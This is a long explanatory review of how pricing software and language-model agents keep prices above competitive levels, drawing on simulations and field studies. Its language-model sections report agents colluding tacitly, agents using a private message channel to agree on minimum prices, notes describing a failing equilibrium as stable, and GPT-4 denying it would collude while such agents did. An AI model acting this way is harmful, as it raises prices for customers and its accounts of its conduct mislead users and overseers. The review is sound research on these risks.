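Drivers lose this protection if just one station uses a different kind of strategy. Hartline and colleagues cite a result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that a simple fixed strategy, which does not respond to the other seller, can keep prices above the competitive level when played against a no-regret learner.

Suppose that station B picks its price by lottery every morning. It charges $2.00 with a probability of 40%, $1.80 with 25% and $1.70 with 35%, regardless of what station A has done. Fuel still costs $1.50 a gallon, and drivers still buy 1,000 gallons a day from the cheaper station. A's best options are to go a cent below one of B's three prices:

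| Station A's price | Chance that B charges more | A's average profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| $1.99 | 40% | $196 |
| $1.79 | 65% | $188.50 |
| $1.69 | 100% | $190 |

A no-regret learner will end up charging $1.99 almost every day. B then sells on days when it draws $1.80 or $1.70, and earns an average of $145 a day. Drivers pay an average of $1.84, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A has no regret of either kind, because $1.99 is its best price. B could earn $480 on one day by charging $1.98, but if it did so every day, A would learn to go lower and both would end up near $1.50.

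Neither station ever punishes the other. B does not need to see A's price, and someone who inspected A's software would find a program that competes as well as it can. Only B has a large regret, about $335 a day. Hartline and colleagues describe a proposal to audit sellers' data for this kind of evidence.

Programs can also fail to compete because they test the same prices at the same time. Hansen and colleagues studied a standard algorithm that tries whichever price might still turn out to be the best. Baek and colleagues explain that when two firms run it in a market without random noise, their programs become identical after two rounds and then always test the same price. Neither program can then learn how much it would earn by undercutting the other.

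### Sellers who leave their rivals out of the calculation

Ordinary pricing software estimates a demand curve from a firm's own past prices and sales, then charges the price that would earn the most on that curve. Many firms leave competitors' prices out of the estimate because they are hard to collect or because a smaller model is easier to fit. Baek and colleagues show that this omission alone can raise prices to the monopoly level.

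In one market that *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) simulates, two sellers with no costs each sell 2.5 − (own price) + 0.4 × (rival's price). The competitive price is 1.56 and the joint-monopoly price is 2.08. A seller that raises its price by 0.1 loses 0.1 in sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only 0.06 if its rival raises its price by the same amount. If the two prices have always moved together, a seller that looks only at its own data will conclude that customers react less to its price than they do, and will estimate its sales as 2.5 − 0.6 × (own price). The most profitable price on that curve is 2.5/1.2, or 2.08, which is the joint-monopoly price.

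Prices can start to move together even if each seller at first experiments independently. In Baek and colleagues' model, two sellers whose starting prices are too low both raise them when they first fit a demand curve. Because both prices rose together, demand looks less sensitive to price in their data, so they raise prices again. If both start with the same average price and experiment very little, any starting price below the competitive price eventually leads to the monopoly price. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting prices lead to prices above the competitive level.

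Baek and colleagues also simulated landlords using this method in a model of the Greater Boston apartment market, with different kinds of apartments and tenants. Rents rose above the competitive level under many starting conditions, and quickly enough to matter. The effect was strongest when the landlords started with similar rents, all above or all below the competitive level.

Wu and Zeevi are less worried. They compare "oblivious" sellers, who leave out their rivals' prices, with "informed" ones, who include them. When oblivious sellers gradually stop experimenting, prices can end up almost anywhere. Three runs with the same settings ended near the competitive price, near the monopoly price and somewhere in between. But if the sellers keep changing their prices at random, they break the correlation and prices become competitive. Each seller has some reason to keep experimenting, because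 one that varies its price much less than its rival learns less and earns less.

Informed sellers also earn more than oblivious ones in the same market. Wu and Zeevi find that if sellers can choose their method, the only strict equilibrium is one in which everyone is informed and prices are competitive. High prices caused by oblivious software should therefore not last among firms that can see each other's prices and compare pricing methods. But firms already earning near-monopoly profits with simple software may see no reason to look for something better, and constant experimentation costs money.

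### What this means for customers

One response would be to require pricing programs to be independent, so that none contains useful information about another. Hartline and colleagues show that this requirement can rule out good learning. They define an information-value-free equilibrium as a correlated equilibrium in which each player could earn at least as much by always playing one fixed action as by following its equilibrium strategy. Each player therefore gains nothing from any pattern that links its actions to the other's.

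A computer given a full description of the game can quickly find an equilibrium of this kind. But Hartline and colleagues construct games in which a program without swap regret never gets close to one when playing against any of a broad class of learning programs, no matter how long they play. In those games, programs that learn well from their own profits inevitably pick up useful information about each other. These artificial games do not model a particular market, so the result does not imply that all pricing software does this. But it does mean that a link between two programs' prices is poor evidence of collusion, since programs that compete well can produce one too.

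Customers can therefore pay near-monopoly prices without any agreement, communication or threat, sometimes only because a demand curve is badly specified. How customers might get lower prices depends on the cause. If the sellers are oblivious, Wu and Zeevi's results suggest that better-informed software would help. If the programs have learned to punish price cuts, a seller with better software would see that undercutting is unprofitable and keep its price high.

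## Experiments with language models as sellers

A Q-learning program starts out knowing nothing about markets and may need a million rounds to learn to keep prices high. A large language model has already been trained on text that includes a great deal about price wars and cartels, and a firm can instruct it in a paragraph of plain English. A language-model agent is such a model with a goal, some information and the power to act, for example to set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI for pricing.

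### Two sellers, two sets of instructions

Fish and colleagues placed two agents in the two-seller logit market from the Q-learning studies, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.93. Each agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and set prices for 300 rounds. Every round it received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, its unit cost, and a ceiling to discourage absurdly high prices. It did not receive the demand formula, and its instructions did not reveal that its rival was a program. GPT-4 keeps no memory between calls, so each agent wrote down its plans and insights every round and got them back in the next. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

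The researchers tested five models as monopolists and chose GPT-4 because it was the only one that found the monopoly price, which it did in all three of its runs.

The experiments used two sets of instructions. Both made the user's long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many strategies. The profit version added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability." The undercutting version encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that pricing below the competitor will typically lead to more sales. Neither mentioned retaliation, price wars or cooperation.

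Each version ran in 21 markets, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Under the undercutting version, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and the sellers captured about 55% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. The profit version's wording, which few regulators would have objected to, led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above even the monopoly level, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum. When asked, agents with the profit version also said that a lower price usually sells more, so the undercutting version had given the agents no new information.

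Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random and when one seller had a better product. When the two sellers had different versions of the instructions, the seller with the undercutting version charged less than its rival and earned more.

To see whether less patient sellers would charge less, Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting version to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. They speculate that mentioning the future at all, even to play it down, may make a model write more about it.

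In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the profit version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers captured about 43% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Two sellers who always charged 1.79 would have captured nearly 90% of it, so prices must have varied a lot between markets or between the two sellers. After two years of progress in language models, prices were still above the competitive level, although GPT-5.2's profits were further from monopoly profits than GPT-4's had been with the same instructions. A follow-up study by the same group found that Claude and Gemini models also tended to price above the competitive level, to varying degrees.

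### Did the sellers expect retaliation?

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design, whether or not the sellers expect retaliation. They also searched the agents' written plans for signs that the agents expected it. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit version.

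A model's stated reasons may have nothing to do with what it does, so the researchers tested whether what an agent wrote in its plan changed its prices. They went back to an early round of a finished market and replaced one agent's plan with a single sentence, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops that could start a price war. They also deleted the agent's insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. Then they let the agent set its next price and compared that price with the original. They repeated this with three different sentences, for both sellers in all 42 markets, in each round from the second to the thirteenth.

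Across these 3,024 comparisons, the sentence about price wars raised the price by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers deleted the insights in both tests, so the deletion cannot explain both the rise and the fall. The sentence about price wars had a larger effect under the undercutting version (0.058) than under the profit version (0.020), perhaps because the profit version already made agents avoid price cuts.

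Plans to avoid price wars therefore raise prices, but the effect of 0.04 is small compared with the gap of about 0.22 between the competitive price and what agents with the undercutting version charged. The effect also doesn't show that a rival would actually have started a price war.

Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on prices in the previous round. Under the profit version, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent responded by cutting its own by about one cent in the next round. Under the undercutting version, it cut its price by about a fifth of a cent. Agents also stayed close to their own previous prices, so the response faded over several rounds.

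This pattern resembles punishment, but it looks too weak to deter price cuts. The estimate for the profit version implies that if two sellers were at the monopoly price of 1.93 and one cut to 1.83 for good, the other would eventually come down to about 1.91. The seller that cut its price would then earn about 0.37 per round instead of 0.34. A larger cut might provoke a stronger response, because the estimate mostly reflects ordinary small changes. Calvano and colleagues settled this question for Q-learning by forcing a price cut and watching the rival for several rounds. Fish and colleagues could have done the same with saved markets, but they measured only the price of the agent whose plan they had changed.

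### Auctions and divided markets

Language models can also hold back as bidders, at the auctioneer's expense. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. If they competed, each would bid the full value and earn nothing. When the agents were reminded that lower bids mean lower payments and higher profits, each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, so the auctioneer received only about 77% of it. When they were reminded instead that higher bids win more auctions, they bid nearly the full value and each earned 0.6%. Each reminder was tested in 12 runs.

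Rivals can also divide a market between them. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 chose how much to produce of two goods. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the good that its rival made more cheaply. Some specialization would make sense under competition too, since it saves costs, but this division leaves the buyers of each good with only one seller.

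### Four models in one market

The experiments so far all had two sellers, usually running on the same model. Lee used the four-seller logit market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05, with different combinations of four models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its maker's cheapest model, running with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. The instructions were a shortened form of the profit version.

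Each of the 11 combinations ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the table shows averages over the last 50 rounds. Consumer surplus would be 1.02 at the competitive price and 0.36 at the monopoly price. A market counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Collusion index Δ | Average price | Markets that settled | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | 0.24 |
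| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | 0.86 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | 0.35 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 0.57 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 | 0.81 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 | 0.92 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.96 |
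| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | 0.98 |

Groups of four Claude agents or four Gemini agents colluded far more than groups of four people who did not communicate did in Exeter. But undercutting was far more tempting for the people in Exeter, because the seller with the lowest price took every customer.

The four GPT agents earned less than competitive sellers would because their prices were too high. In 14 of the 20 markets, their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly level, and many customers stopped buying. Customers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel. The agents' written plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices.

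Some Gemini markets went wrong in a similar way. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets the price never came down. The sellers in those four markets earned less than half the competitive profit, yet in their notes they described a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

### Who leads and who collects

All 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers opened at 2.50. Both prices are above the monopoly level, and prices fell at first in most markets with either model. During the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents responded to about half of all new undercuts by cutting their own price in the next round. After that, they mostly stopped changing their prices, and Gemini agents responded to only 22% of new undercuts and Claude agents to 18%. Market prices then stayed where they had settled, which was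 higher in markets with Gemini, probably because Gemini opened highest.

Sellers that undercut their rivals usually kept the gain. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. Because of this six-cent difference, the DeepSeek agents earned 87% of the monopoly gain and the Gemini agents 59%. Lee found a consistent order of earnings across all six pairings of two models, with DeepSeek first, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Among the first three, the model that kept the price highest earned the least, much as BP lost sales on the days when it led price increases in Perth.

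This pattern does not fit well with the idea that the sellers expected each other to retaliate. Cutting from the monopoly price to 1.60 would have raised a seller's profit by about three quarters, and a Gemini or Claude rival would probably not have responded in the next round. The agents may have learned in the early rounds that rivals answer price cuts with their own, which would be a kind of deterrence. But in the later rounds, it looks more like the sellers had stopped searching for a better price. Den Boer and colleagues made a similar objection to the Q-learning results.

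Mixing models did not reliably protect customers. The average Δ was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with one seller of each model came close to the competitive outcome, and this was the only combination with clear evidence that mixing reduced collusion. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep nearly every market from settling, because the others kept responding to GPT's constant small moves. Customers benefited from this when the other model was Claude or DeepSeek, but much less when it was Gemini.

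Lee ran the experiments in two batches on consecutive days in September 2026. Most results barely changed between batches, but mixing Gemini with GPT seemed to reduce Δ by 0.30 in the first and increase it by 0.43 in the second. Twenty runs are enough to distinguish the results of four Claude sellers from those of four DeepSeek sellers, but too few to measure some smaller differences.

### Sellers with different goals or information

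Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about differences between sellers. They returned to the two-seller market and used a small open-weight DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Its instructions included a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for one meant to consider only the current round. They ran each setup ten times. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

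Two impatient sellers charged the competitive price of 1.47, while two patient ones charged 1.80, or 22% more. The increase was 10% with one patient and one impatient seller, and 7% when both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. Keppo and colleagues then repeated each test five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table also shows the Δ that would result if both sellers charged the average price.

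| Sellers | DeepSeek price | DeepSeek Δ | GPT-5-mini price | GPT-5-mini Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with full information | 1.80 | 0.91 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| Both patient, one without rival's prices | 1.58 | 0.36 | 2.09 | 0.83 |

In both models, prices fell when the sellers differed, which Keppo and colleagues take as confirmation that differences weaken collusion. But two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged so much more than the monopoly price that they earned little more than competitive sellers would. Differences between them brought prices down toward the monopoly level, which made collusion more profitable. Customers gained from the lower prices but still paid at least the monopoly price.

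The theory behind the information test extends the earlier threshold for patience. If a seller has only a probability ρ of noticing that its rival has cut its price, the rival will keep to the collusive price only if

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / [π_D − π_C + ρ(π_C − π_N)].

If the gas stations earn $120 for undercutting, $100 for colluding and $60 for competing, the threshold is one third when the neighbor always notices a price cut, one half when it notices half of all cuts, and two thirds when it notices a quarter.

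The DeepSeek sellers did not behave quite as the theory assumes. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the seller that could not see its rival's prices settled at 1.60. The better-informed seller first tried charging more, got no response, and settled at 1.55. The most profitable reply to a fixed price of 1.60 is about 1.53, so the informed seller was competing fairly hard. Customers paid more than the competitive price mainly because the other seller never lowered its price.

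The impatient seller had the opposite problem. A seller told to care only about current profit (a δ of 0) should ignore the threat of retaliation. Against a patient rival charging about 1.65, it would have earned most by charging about 1.55. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the instruction made it undercut its rival, but only to 1.60.

### Why the two studies disagree

Keppo and colleagues argue that diversity among sellers makes collusion fragile, while Lee found that mixing models made little difference on average. Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of diversity they studied. Keppo and colleagues gave sellers different goals or different information, both of which affect whether the threat of retaliation deters a price cut. Lee varied only the model and gave all sellers the same goal and information.

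Keppo and colleagues also changed only the model, pairing their DeepSeek model with a version less than half its size. The average price was 1.78, almost as high as before, but the sellers took an average of 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Three studies therefore indicate that buying pricing software from different AI companies is weak protection by itself.

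They also used different baselines. Keppo and colleagues began with two sellers that colluded well together, so replacing one with a worse partner was almost certain to lower the price. Lee compared each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets. A market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers had about the same Δ as one with four Gemini sellers and three times the Δ of one with four DeepSeek sellers. Whether this mix helped or hurt customers therefore depends on which sellers they would otherwise have faced.

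In these studies, sellers found it hard to collude with an unpredictable rival. That rival was GPT in Lee's markets and a Q-learning program in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. The Q-learning programs had trained against copies of themselves, and their prices jumped around when they met a language model. The two sellers' prices never settled within 1,000 rounds, and the lower price ended up 2% above the competitive level, or 8% if the Q-learning program kept learning. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs also mostly stopped colluding when they met a new rival, although they learned to collude again given enough time.

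The evidence conflicts on who benefits from price leadership. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger DeepSeek model set a steady price early, and its written reasoning mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times. After the smaller model settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger one cut its price to 1.75 and took more of the customers. The leader therefore benefited in this run, unlike in Lee's markets. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that leading costs a seller money only if it keeps its price up after others have followed.

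### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek sellers. They compared every price with 1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers join, so the table uses the benchmarks that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Average price charged | Share of the price gap |
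|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, though a model might also pick 2.00 because it is a round number. With more sellers, prices fell, as they did with people, but more slowly. Measured against the right benchmark, four sellers charged 23% more than the competitive price, rather than the 11% that Keppo and colleagues report. The five sellers never settled on a price. Their figure is the lowest price in the last round, so the average customer may have paid more.

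These markets also took longer to settle with four sellers (about 540 rounds) than with two or three (about 200). Those 540 rounds would take about a year and a half for a firm that changes its price once a day, but about three weeks for a website that changes prices every hour.

### When rivals run the same model

Sellers that use the same model may more easily settle on one collusive price without talking. When four Claude sellers all open at 2.50, they have a common price before any has seen what the others charge. Fish and colleagues point out that sellers might even share the same instructions, since OpenAI launched a store in 2024 where users can publish customized versions of ChatGPT, including some for pricing.

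Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of how alike agents can be. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model began building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another, several agents gave their first short story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject.

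This similarity does not always lead to cooperation. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings. A shared model can coordinate rivals on low prices as easily as on high ones, and the pricing experiments suggest that which one happens depends on the model. Four Claude sellers agreed on high prices, whereas prices in half of the markets with four DeepSeek sellers ended near the competitive level after a series of one-cent cuts.

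Most real competitors would also give their agents different instructions, data and histories, so the agents would act less alike than copies in an experiment. But if many sellers adopt the same model, a change by its maker could shift prices across a whole market at once.

### Markets with messages

In the experiments described so far, the agents could affect each other only through prices. Anthropic also put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand market where they all paid the same wholesale price. It told each agent to maximize its own profit and gave them a private channel for messages. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

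This is explicit collusion, although nobody told the agents to make such an agreement. They had a goal that an agreement would help them reach, and a way to propose one. People in Exeter also raised their prices in every market once they could exchange messages, so this behavior is not unique to language models.

Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded without the private channel, by matching prices to the cent through a public board of listings. Matching alone does not prove collusion, because two gas stations that compete all the way down to cost also end up with identical prices. The test is how far the matched prices were above the competitive level, but Anthropic's account gives no prices for these markets. It also does not give the number of markets or identify the model the agents used. The message about price wars is good evidence that agents will propose a cartel, but the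 experiments with known benchmarks provide stronger evidence of tacit collusion.

Fish and colleagues cite another simulation, run by the company Andon Labs (2026) with Claude Opus 4.6, in which agents could communicate by means other than prices and did so to collude. They conclude that there might be more collusion in real markets, where sellers usually have such means, than in their own simulated markets, where sellers had none.

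### Agents that know the textbook

Many papers about the logit market are public, so a language model may recognize the setup or repeat what its training text says about firms in this position. In Lee's experiment, more than a fifth of the notes by Gemini and Claude agents, and a third of those by DeepSeek agents, contained some form of the word "collude," although the instructions never mentioned it. When Keppo and colleagues had their DeepSeek model set prices alone, it justified its final price with the textbook method of equating marginal revenue with marginal cost.

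An agent that treats the market as a textbook exercise might be more careful with real customers if it believed that real people would pay the higher prices. Or it might collude just as readily, since real firms would also ask for profit and the same textbook lessons would still apply. These experiments cannot show which would happen. Fish and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which each new paper or court case about algorithmic collusion adds to the text that later models learn from.

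The instructions also left out much that a real firm might include, such as obeying the law, treating customers fairly or protecting the firm's reputation. Including these could change the results a great deal, since a single sentence about undercutting did. But a firm that wanted competitive prices could not rely on asking the model what it would do. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers if it helped set their prices. It answered no and called such conduct illegal and unethical, although months earlier agents running on GPT-4 had kept prices above the competitive level without being told to.

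## Field evidence from pricing software in use

Economists test whether pricing software raises prices for real customers by comparing what sellers charge before and after they adopt it, or by looking for signs that sellers with the same software have stopped competing. Prices could rise after adoption for at least three reasons. The sellers' programs may have learned to collude tacitly, as Q-learning programs did in simulations. A vendor that supplies several rivals may set their prices as a single owner would. Or the software may simply predict demand better than a manager can, and charge more when customers will pay more.

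Each cause should leave a somewhat different pattern in the data:

| Cause | A seller with no rivals nearby | Rivals with different vendors | When prices change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response to demand | Its prices change too | Their prices change too | Soon after adoption, down as well as up |
| Learned tacit collusion | No effect | Their prices can rise | After a period of learning |
| A vendor that coordinates its clients | No effect | No effect | Possibly at once |

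### German gas stations

German gas stations must report every price change to a government office almost immediately, and websites and apps pass the prices on to drivers. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. Neither the stations nor the vendors disclosed who used it, so the researchers had to infer adoption from the prices.

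Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article of the same name. They measured how often a station changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they tested every week as a possible turning point and chose the one when the station's behavior changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if the turning points for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the turning points came in the summer of 2017.

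Even before 2017, adopting stations were in denser areas and had more competitors than other stations. A station with a good manager might also both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. If a brand's headquarters helps pay for the software, its stations will adopt more often for reasons unrelated to conditions on their own streets. The instrument would be misleading if the brand changed something else about its pricing at the same time. But such a change should also have raised margins at stations without local rivals, and margins there barely changed.

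Assad and colleagues' 2021 working paper, which used three habits instead of four, gives the most detailed results. The average station earned 8.3 euro cents a liter over the wholesale price. Each postal code counts as one market.

| Stations | Change in margin, cents per liter |
|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 (9%) |
| Adopters with no rival in the market | +0.3, not significant |
| Adopters with at least one rival | +0.9 (11%) |
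| Two-station markets where one station adopted | −0.8, not significant |
| Two-station markets where both adopted | +3.2 (38%) |

Pump prices in the last group rose by about 4 cents a liter, or €2 on a 50-liter tank. The published study found the same pattern: margins rose only at stations that had rivals, and in markets of two or three stations only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put the average effect at roughly 15% and the effect of full adoption at almost 40%. A notice from the marketing institute MSI (2024) for a later talk by Ershov gives 30%. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction. In the working paper, both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets.

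Better demand prediction does not explain these results well, because it would also benefit a station without rivals. The software may have helped such stations in smaller ways, since their highest prices fell by 1.2 cents.

### A year's delay

In two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by about 0.6 cents in the first six months, 1.2 cents in the next six and 3.9 cents after that. Only the last increase is clearly different from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 7.4 cents.

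The delay is another reason to doubt that the software simply predicted demand better, since better predictions should increase profits soon after installation. It also counts against the idea that the programs had failed to learn to compete, because margins should then have started high and fallen as the programs improved. One would instead expect a slow rise if the programs, or the people supervising them, gradually learned that price cuts were no longer profitable.

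But other changes could have caused the same delay. Managers may have adjusted their settings during the first year, or a vendor may have updated its product. People can also learn slowly, as they did at Perth's gas stations. Only stations that had adopted the software by the end of 2017 were in the data long enough to count toward the last period, so early adopters may account for part of the increase.

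The timing also matches the simulations less well than it seems to. Assad and colleagues note that the profits of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs changed little for more than 500,000 rounds. A program that reconsidered its price every minute would need almost a year to complete that many rounds. At nine price changes a day, the typical rate after a turning point, it would need about 150 years. Programs trained in advance could learn faster, but *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) warns that such mismatches may weaken both the relevance of the simulations and the field evidence.

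The stations' reactions to each other are more direct evidence. After both stations adopted the software, the chance that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but the chance that it matched a price increase did not rise. In markets without adopters, the more expensive station undercut the cheaper one on about three days a month. This almost stopped where both had adopted. The study identified adopters partly by their quicker responses to rivals, which accounts for some of the faster matching. But that does not explain why matching increased only for price cuts, or why it became more common over time.

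Nobody knows whether the stations in these markets used the same vendor. Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted software from the Danish company a2i Systems, which a German trade magazine had described as available there. Yet a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany. The German study is good evidence that software reduced competition, but it does not show whether this happened through learned tacit collusion or coordination through a vendor.

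### Faster reactions

Prices can also rise without either. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied five large online retailers that sell the same over-the-counter allergy drugs. They recorded prices every hour, with more than three million observations for seven brands (online appendix), and found that some retailers could change prices much more often than others and respond automatically to rivals.

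Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* explains how pricing software can raise prices, using the example of a retailer whose software always charges $3 less than a rival. The rival can't win customers from the retailer by cutting its price, because the gap will still be $3 afterward, so the rival has less reason to keep its price low.

In Wu and Zeevi's market, the two sellers' competitive price was 1.56 and their joint-monopoly price was 2.08. Suppose the faster seller installs software that always charges 0.10 less than the slower one. The slower seller's most profitable price is then 2.05, so the software charges 1.95. The slower seller earns 2.52 and the faster one 2.67, compared with 2.44 each under ordinary competition. The faster seller could earn more in the short run by cutting its price to 1.66, but the software keeps the gap at 0.10.

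The slower seller chooses its best response to a rule it can predict, and neither seller has to learn about the other over many rounds. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, treat this as a harm separate from collusion and say that large retailers such as Amazon already use the kind of algorithm that causes it.

The hourly data show that retailers update prices at different speeds, but the conclusion that this raises prices depends on Brown and MacKay's model of how retailers compete. The model does not seem to explain the German results, because it predicts higher prices where only one of two stations had adopted the software, and Assad and colleagues found no such increase.

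### Repricing tools on Amazon

Merchants on Amazon often sell exactly the same product, and many use repricing tools, which change a price automatically when a competitor's price changes. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff 2025) compares prices before and after merchants began to use these tools. At this stage, the software made competition fiercer, and the merchants' own prices fell by about 17% and market prices by about 10%.

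The companies that sell these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price in the hope that others will follow. BP had to work out a similar method for itself in Perth, but a merchant on Amazon can buy one ready-made. When a merchant adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. If the earlier price drop and this rise both applied to the same $100 product, its price would fall to about $90 and then return to just over $100.

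The resulting prices rise and fall like Edgeworth cycles, but Musolff finds a better fit with a model in which merchants choose among a few simple strategies and leave the pricing to the software. In this model, the average price over a cycle can reach the monopoly level. Musolff warns that prices could rise substantially if more merchants adopt such strategies, but so far these cycles are rare, even among products that at least one merchant sells with a repricing tool.

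Merchants also compete for advertising space, which can change how pricing algorithms affect customers. Zhao and Berman's *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers who use algorithms for both prices and sponsored ads. In their data, the link between algorithm use and higher prices weakens or reverses as products become harder for customers to search for.

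Sellers can also use software to carry out an ordinary cartel agreement. *AI and collusion* (2026), by Britain's competition authority, the CMA, describes a 2016 case in which two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used repricing software to keep to the agreement.

### Apartment rents

The vendor is easier to identify in the American rental market. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, searched industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles to find out which building managers used pricing software and when they adopted it. They matched this to annual rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used such software. Two products of similar size, RealPage's YieldStar and its competitor LRO, dominated the market until RealPage bought LRO in late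 2017. Tenants and the U.S. government later sued RealPage.

Calder-Wang and Kim first tested whether the software helped landlords adjust rents to demand. If it did, adopters should have cut rents faster than other landlords in a recession and filled more apartments. If it only coordinated landlords, adopters should have charged more and left more apartments empty. During the downturn from 2008 to 2010, adopters charged less and had higher occupancy than other landlords, so the software did improve their response to demand. During the recovery from 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had lower occupancy, which would be expected under either explanation.

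The second test compared adopters by how many nearby buildings used the same product. Adopters charged higher rents and had lower occupancy where more neighbors used their product. The number of neighbors using the other product made no significant difference. If the software only helped landlords respond to demand, adopters' rents and occupancy should have risen or fallen together as more neighbors adopted it. The pattern looks like coordination among each vendor's clients, although rising costs in some neighborhoods could also have produced it.

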